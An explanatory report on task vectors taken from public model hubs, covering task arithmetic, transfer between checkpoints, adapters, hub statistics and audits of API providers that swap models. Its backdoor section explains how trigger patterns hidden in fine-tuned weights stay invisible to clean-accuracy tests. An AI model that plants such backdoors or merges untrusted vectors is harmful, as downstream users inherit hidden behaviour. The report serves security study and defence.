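# Task vectors from public model hubs: the supply of fine-tuned models and the security risks of downloading them

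## How a fine-tuned model becomes a task vector

A task vector is the difference between the weights of a general-purpose neural network and those of a copy trained further, or fine-tuned, on one task. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone who has both models' files can compute the task vector by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Adding it to the weights of another copy of the original network can give that copy a new ability, and subtracting it can remove one, without further training.

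Public model hubs such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, where anyone can publish and download model files, hold both the fine-tuned models and the base models needed for the subtraction. They therefore supply task vectors even if they don't list any under that name. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this role "task vector as a service" in *BADTV*. The security risk arises because anyone who adds a stranger's vector to a model also adds whatever else the stranger's training put into it.

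### Base models, fine-tuning and CLIP

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they fit a network to a large, general dataset, and the resulting weights are the base model. In fine-tuning, someone, often a different developer, continues the training on a smaller dataset for one purpose, making small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. "Base model" here means one particular file of weights, also called a checkpoint, rather than a design. Two checkpoints can share an architecture, meaning the same layers with the same dimensions, but contain entirely different weights.

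Much of the research on task vectors uses CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. During pre-training, the developers fed in N image-caption pairs at a time and adjusted both encoders so that the N true pairs gave similar lists and the N² − N false pairings gave dissimilar ones.

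That is enough to make a classifier. To sort pictures into dogs, cats and trucks, a user writes "A photo of a dog." and a matching sentence for each other label, encodes the sentences and the picture, and picks the label whose sentence encoding is closest to the picture's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because the user needs no labelled examples. It works well on everyday objects, but Radford and colleagues found that it does poorly on specialised material such as satellite photographs and German traffic signs, which is a good reason to fine-tune. Fine-tuning usually trains only the image encoder, so a CLIP task vector is normally a list of changes to that encoder.

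CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. CLIP classifies more than 90% of them correctly without fine-tuning. A "CIFAR-10 variant" on a hub is a model trained or fine-tuned on those photographs. If it is a fine-tuned CLIP checkpoint, subtracting CLIP's original weights gives a task vector. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights has no pre-trained base to subtract, and subtracting CLIP from it would give nothing useful even if the dimensions matched.

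### Three operations

Write θ_pre for the weights of the base model and θ_t for the weights after fine-tuning on task t. The task vector is

τ = θ_t − θ_pre

with the subtraction carried out weight by weight. Suppose a network had only two weights, (1.0, 2.0) in the base and (1.4, 1.5) after fine-tuning. Then τ = (0.4, −0.5). The user also picks a scaling factor λ, which sets how strongly the vector acts. With λ = 0.5, adding the vector gives (1.2, 1.75) and subtracting it gives (0.8, 2.25). With λ = 1, adding it to the base simply restores the fine-tuned model. Users generally choose λ by trying several values on held-out examples, and the person who published the weights has no say in the choice.

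Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced this "task arithmetic" in 2022, described three operations.

Addition is θ_new = θ_pre + λτ for one task, or θ_new = θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … for several. The second form builds a single model for many tasks from parts that different people trained separately. According to *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025), a combined CLIP model keeps a significant portion of each fine-tuned model's accuracy on its own task.

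Negation subtracts a scaled task vector from the base model's weights, θ_new = θ_pre − λτ, to make the model worse at something. If a developer fine-tunes a language model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting vector from the base, the edited model produces less toxic text than the base did. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) introduces negation with this example, and *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses against social bias and hallucination.

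Analogy combines the two. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, a user can approximate the missing fourth vector from the other three:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ₁τ_C + (λ₂τ_B − λ₃τ_A)

Suppose a company has product reviews labelled as positive or negative, and restaurant reviews with no labels. It can fine-tune one model to predict the text of the product reviews (A), another to predict the text of the restaurant reviews (B), and a third to judge sentiment in the product reviews (C). B minus A represents the change of subject, and adding it to C should help with judging sentiment in restaurant reviews. Ilharco and colleagues found that combining three models this way can improve performance on a fourth task without any data from that task.

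### Why adding weights works at all

It is not obvious that task vectors should work, because a network's output is a highly non-linear function of its weights, and averaging the weights of two randomly chosen networks usually produces a bad network.

The order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, which is part of the trouble. If a layer has one neuron that responds to edges and another that responds to colour, swapping them and their outgoing connections changes the network's list of weights but not what it computes. In symbols, for any permutation matrix P, replacing a layer's weights W and biases b by PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights V by VPᵀ, leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starts end up with different orderings (among other differences), so averaging them mixes the edge detector of one with the colour detector of the other.

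In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) show the effect with CIFAR-10. They trained two image transformers of the same architecture from scratch, with different starting weights and batch orders, then measured the loss at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss was consistently lower when they first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

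Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem, because pre-training has already fixed what each neuron does and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reshuffle those roles. Such models often lie in a single basin, a connected region of weight space where the loss stays low, according to the survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023). Two models have linear mode connectivity when the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly observe this when the models share an early part of their training or when someone has realigned their weights after training.

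A shared basin explains why the points between a base and its fine-tuned copies are decent models. It doesn't yet explain why adding two vectors should give both abilities. Crisostomi offers a more direct account. If fine-tuning consisted of one step of gradient descent over the whole dataset, with step size η, the task vector would be

τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ_pre)

where L_t is the loss on task t, and ∇L_t(θ_pre) is its gradient at the base, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The sum of two task vectors would then be exactly the step that training on both tasks together would take from the same starting point. With more passes over the data the match is only approximate, and the error grows with the square of η and with the curvature of the loss. Actual fine-tuning is some way from the idealised case; a typical CLIP recipe runs for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 images with a more elaborate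 optimiser. So the account makes the success of addition intelligible without guaranteeing it for any given pair of vectors.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identify "weight disentanglement" as the crucial factor in task arithmetic. A model has this property if, after a user adds several scaled task vectors, its output on data from each task is the same as if only that task's vector had been added, and its output on all other data is the same as the base model's. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) states the condition formally, for any choice of scaling factors. The condition nearly restates the goal of task arithmetic, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) treats weight disentanglement and successful task arithmetic as equivalent. The definition is useful because researchers can measure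 departures from it. For CLIP, these departures are small only in a limited region around the base weights, which is one reason large scaling factors or sums of many vectors work poorly. Researchers do not yet know which features of pre-training produce the property.

When adding task vectors fails, the tasks interfere. In the two-weight example, suppose a second task has the vector (−0.4, −0.3). Adding it to the first gives (0.0, −0.8). The changes to the first weight cancel out, so both tasks lose them, and the second weight moves further than it did for either task alone. Much of the work on model merging, which combines several models fine-tuned from one base into a single model, aims to limit this interference. For example, TIES-Merging resolves sign conflicts between vectors before combining them. Crisostomi's method, which separates the directions that different tasks use within each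 layer, gains up to 15 percentage points when merging twenty tasks.

### The same architecture, or the same base?

Hsu and colleagues write that a task vector works with any model that has the same architecture as the base. If that were right, a vector from one CLIP checkpoint would work on every other CLIP checkpoint of that size. There are several checkpoints of ViT-B/16, an image encoder that cuts pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, because research groups have retrained it on datasets such as LAION-2B, DataComp-XL and CommonPool.

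The claim holds for the arithmetic, since lists of the same length can always be added, but not for the result. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) added task vectors from a DataComp-XL checkpoint, unscaled, to a LAION-2B checkpoint of identical architecture. Average accuracy over eight image tasks fell from 62.19% to 54.24%, compared with 92.88% for fine-tuning the LAION-2B model directly. Accuracy improved only on handwritten digit recognition. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of checkpoint pair but tuned the scaling factor on validation data, and the vectors then had almost no effect. The table compares these results, for satellite images (EuroSAT) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), with those of the earlier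 paper by Rinaldi and Capitani's group.

| Study | Vector from → added to | Scaling factor | EuroSAT accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | DataComp-XL → LAION-2B | 1 | 50.15% → 36.07% | 50.05% → 20.33% |
| Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues | DataComp-XL → LAION-2B | tuned | 49.41% → 49.58% | 50.58% → 50.84% |
| Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues | CommonPool → DataComp | 1 | 49.02% → 41.40% | 45.97% → 23.97% |

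The two DataComp-XL rows are consistent if tuning lowers the scaling factor until the vector is too weak to do harm, but this explanation is an inference. Adding a vector can also hurt performance on other tasks. In the CommonPool experiment, adding the house-number vector lowered the model's score by about 16 points on an unrelated control set of images.

Son and colleagues also investigated why the transfer fails by comparing the internal activations of two checkpoints on the same images. Both checkpoints organise the images in much the same way, but along different axes, so the pattern of similarities between images matches closely while the raw numbers hardly correspond. A task vector expresses its changes in the coordinates of its own base, and simply adding it to another base doesn't transfer the knowledge. Their method uses a few labelled examples to rotate the vector into the new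 coordinates, which transfers some of the knowledge. With five examples per class it reached 80.00% on average, still almost 13 points short of fine-tuning.

A different architecture adds a further problem, because the lists no longer match and the user has to pad one with zeros before adding them. In Son and colleagues' test, padding a ViT-B/16 vector to fit a wider model lowered average accuracy from 57.66% to 53.75%.

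The loose sentence in *BADTV* matters little within the paper. The related-work section says that task arithmetic starts from a shared pre-trained base, and the paper assumes a user who builds a model from the same public base as the vector. But anyone downloading from a hub needs to know the exact checkpoint. If a user subtracts the wrong base θ_other, the result is τ + (θ_pre − θ_other), the true task vector plus the difference between two unrelated checkpoints. Adding this back to θ_other at λ = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model, so the mistake can go unnoticed. At λ = 0.5, the user gets the midpoint between θ_other and the fine-tuned model, two networks that were never aligned.

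### Adapters as compact task vectors

A full task vector is as large as the model, which can be many gigabytes for a language model, so many people publish a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The trainer freezes the base model and, for each chosen layer with weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A whose product BA has the same shape as W. The adapted layer uses W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B and A at rank 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the roughly 16.8 million needed for the full change.

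The product BA is the task vector for that layer, stored in factored form, so no subtraction is needed to obtain it. The points above about scaling, interference and the right base also apply to it. To combine two adapters in this form, a user must add the products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, because multiplying after adding the factors introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither task.

Such compression loses little accuracy because ordinary task vectors are already nearly low-rank. Crisostomi took vectors from full fine-tuning, kept only the strongest directions in each layer, and cut storage by a factor equal to the number of tasks while retaining 99% of the accuracy.

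### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Take a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and let the trigger be a small yellow square in the bottom right corner. A photograph of a dog comes out as "dog". The same photograph with the yellow square comes out as "truck", and so does a cat or an aeroplane with the square, because "truck" is the class the attacker chose. Hsu and colleagues write the altered picture as

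x̂ = δ ⊙ mask + (1 − mask) ⊙ x

where x is the original picture, δ is the pattern, the mask equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In other words, the attacker pastes the pattern over one part of the image and leaves the rest alone. For a language model the trigger might be a rare word.

Researchers who test backdoors report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. If it gets 930 of 1,000 unaltered pictures right, its clean accuracy is 93%. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. If the experimenter pastes the yellow square onto 900 pictures of things other than trucks, and the model classifies 882 of them as trucks, the rate is 98%. A model without the backdoor would also misclassify a few of them as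 trucks, so the rate is most informative when compared with the same measurement on a clean model.

An attacker wants both numbers high. A user who tests a downloaded model on ordinary pictures measures only the first, and a backdoored model can score as well on it as a clean one.

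## Counting the supply: how many fine-tuned models the hubs hold and who uses them

On 26 November 2026, Hugging Face hosted 3,273,389 public model repositories. Far fewer would give any particular user a working task vector, because the user needs fine-tuned weights, has to know which base model they came from, and has to be using the same base. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and found that only about one in ten had a declared fine-tuning link.

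### Three million repositories

A repository is a folder of files under one name, usually a set of weights with settings and documentation. Hugging Face lets programs list all the public repositories, so anyone can count them. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports a count from March 2024, and Laufer's group made another in 2025. The November 2026 count comes from a malware scan by Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

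The other figures in the table below are rounder. The earliest is from *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Hugging Face (2026) published one in its spring report, and the analyst firm theCUBE Research relayed two from the summer report. The last is from Huang (2026), chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

| Date | Public model repositories | Source |
|---|---|---|
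| August 2023 | over 300,000 | *Moderating Model Marketplaces* |
| 18 March 2024 | 555,755 | *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* |
| Mid-2025 | 1.86 million | Laufer and colleagues |
| 2025 | over 2 million | Hugging Face |
| January 2026 | 2.43 million | theCUBE Research |
| August 2026 | 2.96 million | theCUBE Research |
| 3 September 2026 | over 3 million | Huang |
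| 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 | Düzgün |

The 2026 counts fit together well. Between January and August the site gained about 530,000 model repositories, or roughly 2,500 a day, and the November total implies about 2,700 a day since then. Growth used to be much slower. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the first million took more than 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022, and the second million took 335. (Every older model carries the date 2 March 2022, so upload dates don't show how the collection grew before then.)

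Rounded company figures need more caution. Huang puts the number of datasets on Hugging Face at more than 500,000, about half the number in the company's own summer report. These counts also leave out other hubs, such as ModelScope and Kaggle, although Laufer and colleagues describe Hugging Face as the largest public repository of models.

Huang's figure appeared in the announcement that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. The price consists of about $11.9 billion in cash for stockholders and up to $1 billion in equity to retain employees, according to *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. The purchase needs regulators' approval, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion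 date.

Nvidia's Hugging Face deal had not closed in late October 2026. The US Justice Department was then asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia hardware. Ownership matters for security because the owner sets the rules on uploads, scanning and labels for most of the models described here. In 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy.

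### Family trees from a self-declared tag

To find out which models descend from which, Laufer and colleagues first collected every model's metadata, a record with its name, upload date, download count and tags. The site returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they paged through the lists until they had all 1.86 million. They then requested each model's card, the documentation page its uploader writes, one model at a time.

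The links come from a tag called base_model, which names a fine-tuned model's parent. Similar tags mark adapters, merges and quantised copies. A quantised copy is the same model with its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its children gives a family tree, as long as we leave out merges, which have several parents.

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family tree of 147 models. The base model has 18 children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations. Some lineages elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

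Laufer's group found 191,072 fine-tuning links across the whole site, one for each fine-tune with a declared parent. Their counts of longer chains show that 40,922 of these models, about 21%, had a parent that was itself a fine-tune, and 10,965 had at least three rounds of declared fine-tuning behind them.

For these models "the base" is ambiguous. Suppose someone fine-tunes A to get B, and someone else fine-tunes B to get C. Subtracting B from C gives only the second person's changes. Subtracting A gives both people's, because

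C − A = (C − B) + (B − A)

A user who wants a task vector for A will probably compute the second difference and so import whatever the first person's training put into B, even if the second person was careful and honest.

The figure of 191,072 also leaves out adapters, which are ready-made task vectors. There must be many adapters and quantised copies. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links, which suggests that at least 129,000 of the links were not fine-tunes. Few of these would be merges, which the group found considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

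The method's main weakness is that it relies on what uploaders declare. If an uploader leaves out the tag, the model looks unrelated to its parent, so an unknown number of fine-tunes are missing from the trees. An uploader can also name the wrong parent, by mistake or on purpose. The method doesn't treat different sizes of one release as relatives, which is the right choice for task arithmetic because they have different numbers of weights.

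Documentation could fill some of the gaps, but it gets shorter with each generation of derivative models. About 67% of the models had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. Nearly every model in a family tree had one, though some were only a few characters long. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

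Parent and child models also had different licences in about 15% of the links, and the change was usually from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts what people may use a derivative for, but when children of Gemma-licensed models switched licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such use restrictions. A developer who trusts the label on the last model in a chain may be wrong about the legal terms as well as the weights.

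### How much of the supply fits one base

Task vectors combine well only when they come from the same base, so the size of each family matters more than the size of the hub. Laufer and colleagues counted 119,795,843 pairs of fine-tunes with the same immediate parent. The 191,072 fine-tunes form about 18.3 billion possible pairs, so two picked at random would share a parent about once in 150 tries. Users don't pick at random, but someone who takes the first model that performs the task they want will usually end up with the wrong base.

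Their counts also limit how large the largest family could be. A parent with n fine-tunes contributes n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three siblings, and the whole site had 193,010,561,824 such groups in mid-2025. If one parent accounted for all of them, it would have had about 10,500 fine-tunes, so no checkpoint, CLIP or otherwise, can have had more declared fine-tunes than that. The true maximum is lower because many families contributed to the total. The limit doesn't cover adapters or models without the tag.

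A count of models fine-tuned from CLIP would have to start from the base_model tag and the exact checkpoint. Searching the hub for "CLIP" would also return checkpoints that other groups trained from scratch with the CLIP method, which are separate bases. Searching for "CIFAR-10" would return classifiers fine-tuned from other image models. It would also miss some models fine-tuned from CLIP, because the dataset label may not name CIFAR-10. The label that Laufer and colleagues found most often in the site's metadata is "imagefolder", a generic name for a directory of pictures, which could hold CIFAR-10 or any other images.

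Even if a search finds a CIFAR-10 model with the right CLIP parent, the model may still need work. If its trainer added a new output layer for the ten classes, the base model has no matching weights to subtract, so the user has to leave that layer out and build the classifier from the text encoder as before.

Copies inflate the totals further. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes statistics on AI, warns in its methodological note *Hugging Face* that it can't rule out double counting in data from the site. Someone may download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result under a new ID, and the OECD's method can't tell the new model from an original.

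The OECD estimates what it would cost to train the models on the site from scratch, so it treats a fine-tune as a near-duplicate of its base. A count of task vectors should include fine-tunes and treat re-uploads and conversions as the duplicates. Subtracting a base from its own quantised copy, for example, leaves only rounding error.

The number of models derived from Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model that tags Qwen is included. The summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives a total of 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news report on the fall figures, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

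That is several times the number of derivatives of Meta's models, but the 170,000 are not all interchangeable task vectors, because Qwen comes in many versions and sizes, each with its own weights. Many of the derivatives are conversions to GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the summer report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. If the total of 151,448 includes them all, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

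### Who downloads the models

Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts there. By September 2026, it had more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies, according to Huang. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, now fetch models too, and the summer report tracks them as a separate source of traffic.

These users download a very small part of what the site offers. The summer report, as relayed by theCUBE Research, found that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 of 2.96 million repositories, and the other 2.9 million shared the remaining 0.8% of downloads. The spring report had found that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

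In spring, Hugging Face wrote that approximately half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, but the figure in the summer report was 85.6%. New uploads can't explain the increase. The figures imply that the number of models with at least 200 downloads fell from about a million (half of two million) to about 426,000 (14.4% of 2.96 million), but a model's lifetime total doesn't go down. Unless the site deleted hundreds of thousands of these models, the reports must have counted downloads or models differently. The finding that downloads are extremely concentrated among the most popular models is more reliable.

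Download counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on what counts as a download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which used Hugging Face's entire history of model downloads, reports 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Yet The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The paper must use a much stricter definition of a download. A raw count includes every automated test that fetches the model again, and Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the figures for small models. A million downloads may therefore come from a million people or from a few thousand servers that download repeatedly.

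The "likes" that users give a model are a poor guide to how much it is used. According to The AI Wire, only one model appeared in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of them dated from 2022, though some of those may be older because of the site's backdating. Models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as the CLIP checkpoints discussed above, accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion accounted for 1%.

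Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share of development fell from around 70% to roughly 37%. Hugging Face describes many of these individuals and small groups as intermediaries who quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. Qwen's own team, for example, published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Someone who chooses a model because it comes from a well-known company can therefore easily end up downloading a file published by someone they don't know.

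The concentration of downloads limits the harm that a typical malicious upload could do, because hardly anyone downloads it. This protects users of task arithmetic less. Someone who needs a vector for an unusual task and one exact base model may find only a handful of candidates, probably among the millions of models with few downloads, where fewer people have had a chance to notice a problem. If someone who downloads one of these models merges its vector into a popular model and publishes the result, everyone who downloads the merged model receives the vector too, but the original repository's download count doesn't include them.

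## How downloading task vectors differs from machine learning as a service

The name "task vector as a service" (TVaaS) comes from *BADTV*, in which Hsu and colleagues expect hubs to develop into something distinct from machine learning as a service (MLaaS). In MLaaS, a provider runs a model on its own computers and customers send it inputs. *BADTV* names Hugging Face as a TVaaS provider, and its example of a user is a researcher who needs to classify several kinds of medical image and has no computer-vision expert. The researcher requests a task vector for each kind and adds them all to one base model, much as a phone user installs apps.

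Hubs usually list models rather than task vectors. Hsu and colleagues' count of about 13,000 image-classification task vectors on Hugging Face is a count of models. The hub only stores and delivers files, so the user has to identify the right base model, subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model, choose the scaling factor and test the result. Adapters are closer to ready-made task vectors, because an adapter file already contains the change in weights.

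Whether a hub is a "marketplace" depends on the definition. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* treats third-party uploads as the key feature, so Hugging Face qualifies even if nobody sells anything, as do sites such as Civitai and PixAI, where amateurs exchange tuned versions of image generators. A marketplace in the ordinary sense has prices, but most files on the hubs are free. *Viz* (2024) proposed a marketplace with prices, where people would upload language models fine-tuned with adapters for sale or lease. Paying customers could expect some support, whereas someone who uploads a free model usually owes its users nothing and may abandon or delete it. TVaaS is therefore a reasonable name for how people can use a hub, but it suggests obligations that hubs and uploaders haven't taken on.

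### Renting a model and downloading one

An MLaaS customer's program sends inputs to the provider and receives the model's outputs through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that the provider's computers accept. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that these interfaces usually don't reveal the model's architecture or weights. *Michscan* (2025) lists five commercial examples, including Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud AutoML, and classes them all as "black-box". Providers manage the computing resources and commonly charge by use, according to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025).

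The table compares the typical case of each arrangement.

| | MLaaS | Downloading from a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The user, along with everyone else who downloads them |
| Who runs the model | The provider | The user |
| Who sees the user's data | The provider and any reseller in between | Only the user, unless the downloaded files contain code that sends data out |
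| How payment works | Customers usually pay by use | Most files are free, and users pay for their own computing |
| Can the user inspect the model? | Only its outputs | Its weights, settings and outputs |
| Can the user combine it with others? | Only by passing outputs from one model to another | Yes, by adding or merging weights from the same base |
| Who can update it? | The provider, at any time and for every customer | The uploader can publish a new version, but users keep the old one until they replace it |
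| Who can recall it? | The provider, by switching it off | The hub can delete its own copy, but not copies that users already have |
| Who answers for faults? | The provider, within its terms of service | Usually nobody except the user |

Some arrangements fall between downloading a model and using machine learning as a service. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that banks, hospitals and governments often use private deployments, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. It also describes intermediaries that resell access to someone else's model.

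The two arrangements also create different conflicts of interest. An MLaaS provider may worry that a customer will send enough queries to train a copy of its model (model extraction). This isn't a concern on a public hub, where anyone can download the weights. Customers of a language-model service may also be at risk from each other, because the provider often processes their requests together and reuses stored computation between them. Zhou and colleagues report attacks that infer other customers' prompts from small differences in response time. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone doesn't face this risk.

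### Checking which model a provider runs

An MLaaS customer hands over data and gets back an answer, together with the provider's claims about which model produced it and how much text it processed. Zhou and colleagues define an honest service partly by the condition

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

for every input x in the customer's workload. M* is the model the customer contracted for, S is whatever the provider actually runs, D measures the distance between their distributions of outputs, and ε is a small tolerance. The provider must also charge the published price for the text it processed. Cryptography and special hardware can help to protect customers against a dishonest provider, but Zhou and colleagues found no such mechanism that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation. Customers can, however, run statistical tests from outside.

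Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, collecting several replies to each prompt because the replies vary at random. The auditor then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, counting the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). Let a be the average count for two replies from the reference, b for two from the API, and c for one of each. The test uses

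a + b − 2c

which is zero on average if the two models are the same, and tends to be larger if replies match better within each source than between them. To find out how large the number gets by chance, the auditor can repeat the calculation with two sets of replies from the reference. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%.

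In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The endpoints offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave different output from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, the test would flag only one or two of 31 endpoints that used Meta's weights unchanged. Some of the 11 differed from Meta's weights by more than a different language model would have. The test doesn't identify the reason, which could be cost-cutting, a watermark or a software mistake. The other 20 endpoints may also differ from Meta's weights, since the test misses some changes.

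Later work monitored services continuously instead of auditing them once. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each service reported for the first token of its reply and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of tracking, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate.

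The changes remain "suspected" because the providers didn't confirm them. When the group asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the API returns probabilities. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but adapter training was much harder to detect because it changes the weights far less.

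A second method needs only the text of the replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts for which a model gives two possible first tokens almost equal probability, so that a tiny change in its weights changes which one is more likely. With these prompts they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper also recounts how infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

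A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect because most replies still come from the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model, and can detect infrequent substitution with few queries.

The evidence of model substitution is strongest for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", used in 187 academic papers. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 through the reseller's own accounts without documenting where the requests go. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three popular services by comparing their answers with those typical of known models, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API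 and about 37% through the three resellers. Such comparisons can't prove which model was running, and the group doesn't extend its results to the other 14 services. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so customers would have had trouble finding anyone responsible if something went wrong. In this respect, buying from a shadow API resembles downloading from an unknown uploader, except that the buyer also sends the service data.

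### What the downloader has to check

Users who download a model avoid most of these problems because they keep the file. The weights stay the same until the user replaces them, and the user's data can stay on their own computer. Downloadable weights also make it easier to check MLaaS providers. For example, Gao and colleagues needed Meta's released weights to show that the Llama endpoints differed. If a model's weights are secret, an outsider can usually only compare the service with its own past behaviour.

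But the downloader has to run files from a stranger. Some file formats can execute code when a program loads them, and if that code sent data elsewhere, the user would lose the privacy advantage. Even a file that contains only numbers may have a backdoor, and Hsu and colleagues point out that users can't easily verify a task vector from its parameter values. Users can inspect downloaded weights in more ways than a model behind an API, but they still need to know what to look for.

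Task arithmetic makes models harder to test than ordinary downloading does. An MLaaS provider can test the same model that its customers use. When a user adds three vectors from three uploaders to a base model, the result is a new model that none of the uploaders can have tested. Each may have tested their own vector honestly without knowing how the combination behaves.

Renting a model doesn't eliminate the risk from uploaded files. MLaaS providers may use checkpoints, adapters and software from outside suppliers, and Zhou and colleagues treat this supply chain as a separate boundary at which an attacker could introduce a backdoor. A large provider may have security staff to examine what it downloads, but its customers generally can't tell whether those checks were done.

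### Apps that run on the hub

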